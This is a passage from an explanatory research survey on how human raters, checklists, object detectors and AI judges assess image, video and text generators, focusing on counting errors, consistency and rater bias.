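A generator can produce good-looking shots without keeping the video consistent. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots each, and AI evaluators scored the results from 0 to 1. ShotStream had the highest score for visual fidelity (0.994) but the lowest for keeping objects in a consistent state (0.573). Seedance, the best generator overall, scored 0.981 and 0.928 on these measures when it had a separate prompt for each shot.

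The evaluators score different properties on different scales, so these numbers can't show exactly how much worse consistency is than appearance. Comparing generators is more informative. ShotStream and Seedance score equally on how attractive their shots are, but very differently on consistency.

By contrast, when Lin and colleagues' raters scored single videos from eight generators on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave seven of the generators higher marks for keeping objects consistent than for matching the prompt. Across all eight, the averages were about 3.0 for consistency and 2.7 for matching the prompt. The generators may be better at consistency when they don't have to handle several shots, or the raters may have missed some of the changes, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

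People can judge continuity across cuts when they have specific questions. Ten experts rated 25 of the PersonaShot sequences using detailed criteria, with an alpha of 0.76. Their agreement makes a strict ceiling less plausible, although they could still have shared some blind spots. Judging continuity also takes work, since a rater who checks ten important objects after each of four cuts has to make 40 comparisons.

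The raters may not be the main cause of the generators' errors. Some of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested generate each shot independently. If such a system draws the second bowl with no record of the first, it can easily draw the wrong number of apples, even if no rater has ever judged its output.

### Long texts

A reader can go back to earlier parts of a long text, but the difficulty is remembering what to look for. If a story says on page two that a woman is an only child, and her brother appears on page nine, the reader has to recall the earlier sentence to notice the contradiction.

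Checking every pair of statements for contradictions quickly becomes impractical as a text gets longer. A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 statements make 4,950 pairs. Readers instead rely on a new sentence to remind them of an earlier one that conflicts with it.

In 1982, Arthur Glenberg and colleagues asked people to look for contradictions in short texts. Readers often missed them, even when the conflicting sentences were next to each other, and still believed they had understood the text well. Viewers can be similarly overconfident about how many changes they would notice.

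Readers also miss factual errors in chatbots' answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected 541 answers to medical questions, averaging about eight sections each. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed sections where someone, or an AI judge based on GPT-5, had reported a possible error.

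A single first-pass annotator caught 20–21% of the errors in the final set, while the AI judge caught 71–80%. The comparison is biased towards the AI judge, because its own reports helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. Runs of the judge that had not contributed to the selection caught fewer errors, but still far more than one annotator did.

The true number of errors is also uncertain. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Catching some of the missed errors required medical knowledge, so better memory or more careful reading wouldn't have been enough. The study is evidence that labels on long answers are incomplete, but it doesn't measure how often readers miss contradictions.

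Its comparison of whole answers and individual sections is more relevant to preference votes. When annotators rated an answer of three or more sections as fully accurate, at least one section usually contained an error. A rater who compares two long answers usually gives a single overall verdict and can easily overlook a wrong sentence. Time pressure makes this worse, as it did for the evaluators in Wen's study who had three minutes for a long passage.

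Language models produce inconsistent stories. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues at the University of Washington compared stories by language models with human-written originals, and their detector found plot holes more than twice as often in the generated ones. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also planted plot holes in human-written stories and asked language models to find them. The models became less accurate as the stories grew longer, so at least part of the problem seems to lie in how models keep track of long texts, and better votes from raters might not fix it.

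## Can better questions, tools or AI judges remove the limit?

Narrower questions and checklists capture information that quick preference votes leave out, and they have helped image generators follow prompts. But to answer a question such as how many apples are in an image, a person or a program still has to count them. Object detectors and vision-language models can do much of that work, though they also miscount, especially in crowded scenes. An AI judge trained on people's labels can also learn their mistakes.

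### Marking the fault

Asking raters to point out faults makes them look for faults. Liang, He and colleagues used this idea in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* to collect RichHF-18K, which contains annotations on about 18,000 generated images. Annotators clicked on places that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and on the words in the prompt that the image didn't show correctly. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

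Three people annotated each image, and about 85% of the time their scores differed by no more than one point. At least one of the three marked something implausible in 93% of the test images and a mismatch with the prompt in 86%.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the annotations. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.69 for plausibility but only 0.47 for the match to the prompt. It found about a third of the words annotators had flagged, and about 61% of the words it flagged were right. Liang and colleagues suspect that the labels for mismatches are noisy, partly because it isn't clear how to mark a missing object. If the prompt asks for seven apples and the image has six, there is no seventh apple to click on, and if the image has eight, any of them could be the extra one. Clicking on the word "seven" avoids this problem.

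The team may have lost some information by counting a word as wrong only if most of the three annotators flagged it. Suppose each annotator notices a wrong number 30% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of the three would then notice it in 22% of cases, and at least one would in 66%. Accepting a single flag would therefore catch three times as many errors. It would also produce more false alarms, which a second, slower check could remove.

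To test whether the annotations could improve a generator, the team used the model's plausibility scores to choose training images for Muse, which had not made any of the images in the dataset. Six people compared Muse's images from before and after this training and found the new ones more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. This is good evidence that detailed feedback can reduce visible flaws, but the comparison didn't cover counts or positions.

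### When more questions don't help

Detailed feedback is not always better than a single score. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 images, each scored by nine people on how satisfied they were with it. One reward model learned directly from the average score. Others first predicted narrower properties, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined those predictions into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's satisfaction better, even before counting the cost of the extra labels.

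In a second experiment, the researchers defined a good image by a fixed rule based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a reward model that learned those three properties did better than one that learned only the final verdict. Adding other properties helped little, and a model that learned only the wrong ones did much worse. Narrow labels therefore seem to help when the developer knows which properties matter.

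The first result is not a strong argument against asking raters to count. It concerned general satisfaction, which may depend very little on the number of apples, whereas a developer who wants exactly seven apples knows that the number matters. An AI model supplied all the narrow labels in both experiments, so the study doesn't show how well people's answers would have worked.

It does give an idea of how much time more questions would take. People took an average of 53 seconds to say which of two images they preferred overall, and between 13 and 56 seconds to compare them on a single property. Answering all eight questions about image quality would take about three minutes. Many of the answers would also be uninformative, because people were unsure which image was more distorted in 31% of cases and which was funnier in 99%. Asking about number only when the prompt states one would save time.

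### Turning the prompt into a checklist

A checklist does this automatically by including only questions that the prompt raises. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each image. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Some questions depend on others. If an image has no apples, the questions "Are there seven apples?" and "Are the apples red?" both count as failed without going to the judge, which might otherwise answer yes to the second because of a red tablecloth. When the researchers removed this rule, the generator they trained won only 45.8% of comparisons with the one trained using the full method.

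To check the judge, they had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person on 93.0% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, which they used for training because it was easier to run, agreed on 91.9%, which leaves roughly one and a half disagreements per image, at about 18 questions each. That figure averages over all kinds of questions, and the judge could be much less accurate at counting apples than at telling whether there is one.

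The benchmark consists of 310 long prompts from Arena users, each with a checklist of about 30 questions. The best of 11 commercial image systems met 85.5% of the requirements and the worst met 52.3%. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena's public leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on the checklist, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena and tenth on the checklist. The study concludes that popularity is a weak guide to whether a system follows prompts. But the same three systems lead both lists, and the rank correlation across all 11 is about 0.65, so votes do seem to partly reflect how well systems follow prompts.

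The conflict between preference scores and checklist scores is clearer in training. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on HPSv3 alone, its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but its checklist score fell by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 8% without improving its preference scores.

Simply adding the two rewards works poorly, because the one that varies more from image to image dominates the sum. The researchers therefore put both on the same scale first, by comparing each image with others for the same prompt:

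scaled reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With this method, being one standard deviation above average in beauty earns an image the same credit as being one standard deviation above average on the checklist, even if the raw beauty scores are ten times as spread out. Training FLUX.1-dev this way on PickScore and the checklist together raised its checklist score by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 6.8% but lowered its PickScore by 2.5%.

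In a blind comparison using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, people also slightly preferred images from the generator trained with both rewards. They chose them over the original generator's images 56% of the time, and over images from a generator trained only on PickScore 56% of the time.

### What each part adds

The October 2026 work by Ban and colleagues extended this method using about five million Arena votes and measured its parts separately. An AI judge compared images from each trained version of the generator FLUX.2-dev with images from the original, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

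| Rewards used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Win rate, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, and a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with penalties for known tricks | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Neither reward helped much alone, and combining them gave the largest improvement. The later additions raised the score by another seven points in Gemini's scoring but by less than two in GPT-5.4's. Each row reports the best of five checkpoints from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

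The check for unwanted additions matters most for counting. A checklist that asks only whether things are present can encourage a generator to draw too much, so this check adds questions about whether the image is free of things the user didn't want. In one example, the prompt asked for toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Eight apples could similarly pass if the judge reads "seven" as "at least seven".

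More votes still helped when the checklist was in place. The win rate was 53.7% with a preference model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Gains came slowly after the first 100,000 votes, as the cost reading predicts, but these are overall win rates, so they could reflect better taste rather than more accurate counting.

The full method raised FLUX.2-dev's score on Arena, where real users vote, by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original version. But these are the same kind of quick votes that trained the preference reward, so they can't show whether the new version counts any better.

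A checklist also can't be more accurate than the model that answers it. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to split prompts into smaller questions and answer each one. Its accuracy on a test of visual checking rose from 64.2% to 73.6% for spatial relations, but only from 48.9% to 55.9% for counting. A version trained to give a single true-or-false verdict reached 56.6% on counting, so splitting the prompt seems to have added nothing there beyond the gain from ordinary training. This makes sense, because a question like "Are there seven apples?" can't be split further.

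### How detectors miscount

An object detector is the most obvious tool for answering that question. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. A program then counts the boxes that score above some cut-off. The program misses faint or unusual apples if the cut-off is too high, and counts shadows and reflections if the cut-off is too low.

Overlapping objects cause a different problem. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, so many systems delete boxes that overlap heavily. When one apple sits in front of another, this step can delete the box for one of the apples. That would help explain why GenEval's detector struggled with overlapping objects of the same kind, and perhaps why Yue and Vance found undercounts in crowded scenes.

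Detectors also count only visible objects. People can often work out what is hidden, for example when a box covers part of a neat grid of cups. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in vision-language models with 924 real and 1,250 artificial images, each with a black box over part of a regular pattern.

The number of cups hidden behind a box in a photograph has a right answer, but nothing exists behind the box in a generated image. Whether a generated bowl "contains" seven apples when only five are visible is therefore a matter of interpretation. A detector that counts five is not really wrong, but a generator trained on its counts may learn to spread all seven apples out in plain view. This could be one reason Hong and colleagues saw simple, object-centred scenes after training with a detector.

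### How well vision-language models count

Vision-language models can use context in ways that detectors can't, but many of them still miscount small groups. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dots and photographs. For the dots, it measured each model's exact range, the largest number up to which the model counted correctly at least 80% of the time. The table shows six of the models.

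| Model | Exact range, dots | Exact counts, photos of 2–10 objects | Exact counts, photos of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |

The study describes all nine models as close to perfect on up to four dots. Beyond four, the models differ greatly, though some of their ranges are very uncertain, and Claude Sonnet 5's could be anywhere from 6 to 50. Photographs are harder than dots for the strong models too, and even the best were right only about 20% of the time with 61 to 80 objects.

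The middle column matters most for the apples. The two Gemini models miscounted about one photo in ten, which is probably good enough for a training reward if the errors are random, since Angluin and Laird's result allows for far more noise. Qwen3-VL-8B miscounted more than a third. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what the best judges can do now. But a developer who has to score millions of images may choose a small, cheap model.

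Counting is only one part of seeing accurately. In Wei, Peng and colleagues' *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), 25 models described images crowded with detail, and a description scored zero if it got any essential fact wrong. The best model scored 70%, and the researchers note that even top systems still miscount objects and reverse spatial relations.

### Do models miscount the way people do?

Models' counting errors superficially resemble people's. Models are nearly exact up to about four objects and tend to undercount large groups. There was also some early evidence of a deeper similarity. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024) tested whether models' errors grew in proportion to the number of objects, as Weber's law says people's do. The errors of GPT-4V, one of the best models at the time, followed this pattern for images of people,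 butterflies and picture cards, but not for apples or dots. Gemini's errors mostly did not follow it, and two older models made mistakes even with one or two objects.

Models, like people, seem to do better with time to reason. When Jia's group switched off hidden reasoning, GPT-5 mini's exact range fell from 7 to 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 7 to 4. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a median of about 3,100 hidden tokens to answer a question about 150 dots. Its very long range therefore probably comes from something like counting, and it would be unfair to compare it with what a person can do at a glance.

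But counting objects one by one, the method that works best for people, mostly failed for the models. Jia and colleagues let each model put a numbered tag on every object and look at the result. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 66% to 79% on small groups in photographs, but GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dots fell from 48% to 18%. GPT-5 mini's tags often missed the objects, and its answers often didn't match the number of tags. Models also rarely checked their work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added more tags after seeing its first set in only 17% of cases.

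Crowding makes objects harder for people to count, but it hardly affected the better models in one study. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on artificial images of 1 to 100 objects. Squeezing the objects into a smaller area left the better models' accuracy at about 78%. The objects never overlapped, though, so they were easier to count than apples in a real bowl. The models also chose from twelve answers, such as 5, 7, 11 and 18, so they never had to tell seven from eight.

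The same study suggests that the errors arise at a different stage than they do in people. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the number of objects from each layer of a model, and it could do so from early layers of the part that processes the image. Differences in accuracy between models came mainly from the language part, which turns that information into an answer. Jia and colleagues cite similar findings in two other 2026 papers, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* by Pang, Hou and colleagues and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* by El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues.

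So the models count accurately over a similar range to people, but seem to be limited by a different cause. On Cheyette's account, a person who glances at eight apples doesn't take in enough information to be sure of the number. A model may have the information but fail to use it in its answer. Further training could plausibly fix that, but no amount of training lets people count eight apples at a glance.

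If the causes differ, people and models should often make mistakes on different images. Suppose a rater miscounts 8% of images and a model 11%. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on fewer than 1% of images. A developer could accept the count when the rater and model agree and ask for a careful recount when they don't, much as Cecil and Freedman sent disputed medical answers to experts. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both do worse in crowded scenes and may undercount the same ones.

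### Judges that learn from raters

That independence disappears if the judge has learned to count from the raters' own labels, because it then learns their shared bias too.

A judge can also amplify a small bias, as training a generator does. The raters who underestimated by 10% preferred eight apples to seven in only 53% of votes. But a judge trained on those votes picks eight every time if the developer uses only its verdict and ignores its confidence.

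Checking the judge against people would not reveal the problem. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of images, all in the same direction. A judge that copies all their mistakes agrees with them 100% of the time, while a judge that counts perfectly agrees only 90%. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the less accurate one. The 93.0% agreement in the Arena-T2I Hard study has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since one person provided all the answers.

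Using several judges doesn't help if they all learned from similar votes. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of four preference rewards (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward). The trained model won only 38% of comparisons with the original, and the researchers conclude that combining the rewards amplified a bias toward attractive images common to all four. With FLUX.1-dev, the same combination made no difference. The experiment is about taste, not eyesight, and the weighting of the rewards could also explain the result. No study seems to have measured whether an AI judge inherits people's counting errors.

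The wide spread in Jia's results suggests that limits learned from human raters are not the main cause of today's counting errors. If the models had all learned a limit of four from hurried raters, they should all count exactly up to a similar number, but that number runs from 3 to 150. Reward models trained only on preference votes are more likely to learn the raters' limit than general models, which learn about number from many other sources.

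Developers can reduce the risk by training judges on labels that don't depend on a rater's quick look. The label can come from how a pair was made (SpatialScore), from people told to count (GeckoNum), or from a program (Flow-GRPO). A small set of careful counts is also enough to test a judge, because a shared bias produces errors mostly in one direction.

### What is left for people

Before a tool can count apples, someone has to decide what qualifies as one. Kajić's raters disagreed about fried eggs and half coconuts because there was no agreed rule for whether to count them. A detector would have applied whatever rule it had learned, which would only have masked the disagreement. The developer has to decide whether to count a half-eaten apple or an apple's reflection in a mirror, and write that decision into the instructions or the program.

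People also have to decide when a wrong number matters. A user who asks for an Impressionist painting of a country road may be happy with a woman walking along it, but a user who asks for a diagram of seven apples won't accept eight. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort prompts by how strictly the user seemed to mean them, and checked for unwanted additions only on the strict ones. When they applied the check to every prompt, the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time.

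Judging beauty still seems to need human votes as well. In Arena-T2I Hard, replacing PickScore with a checklist about aesthetic quality made results slightly worse, and training took about ten times as much computing. Quick votes are a reasonable way to collect these judgments, because an image that people like at a glance has largely succeeded.

The hardest job to hand over may be noticing faults that nobody has thought to check for. After their first round of training, Ban and colleagues went through 205 of the new generator's images that had lost to the original generator's. They found that the new generator repeatedly added garbled writing that no one had asked for and made storybook illustrations look like photographs. They could write questions to catch these faults only after finding them.
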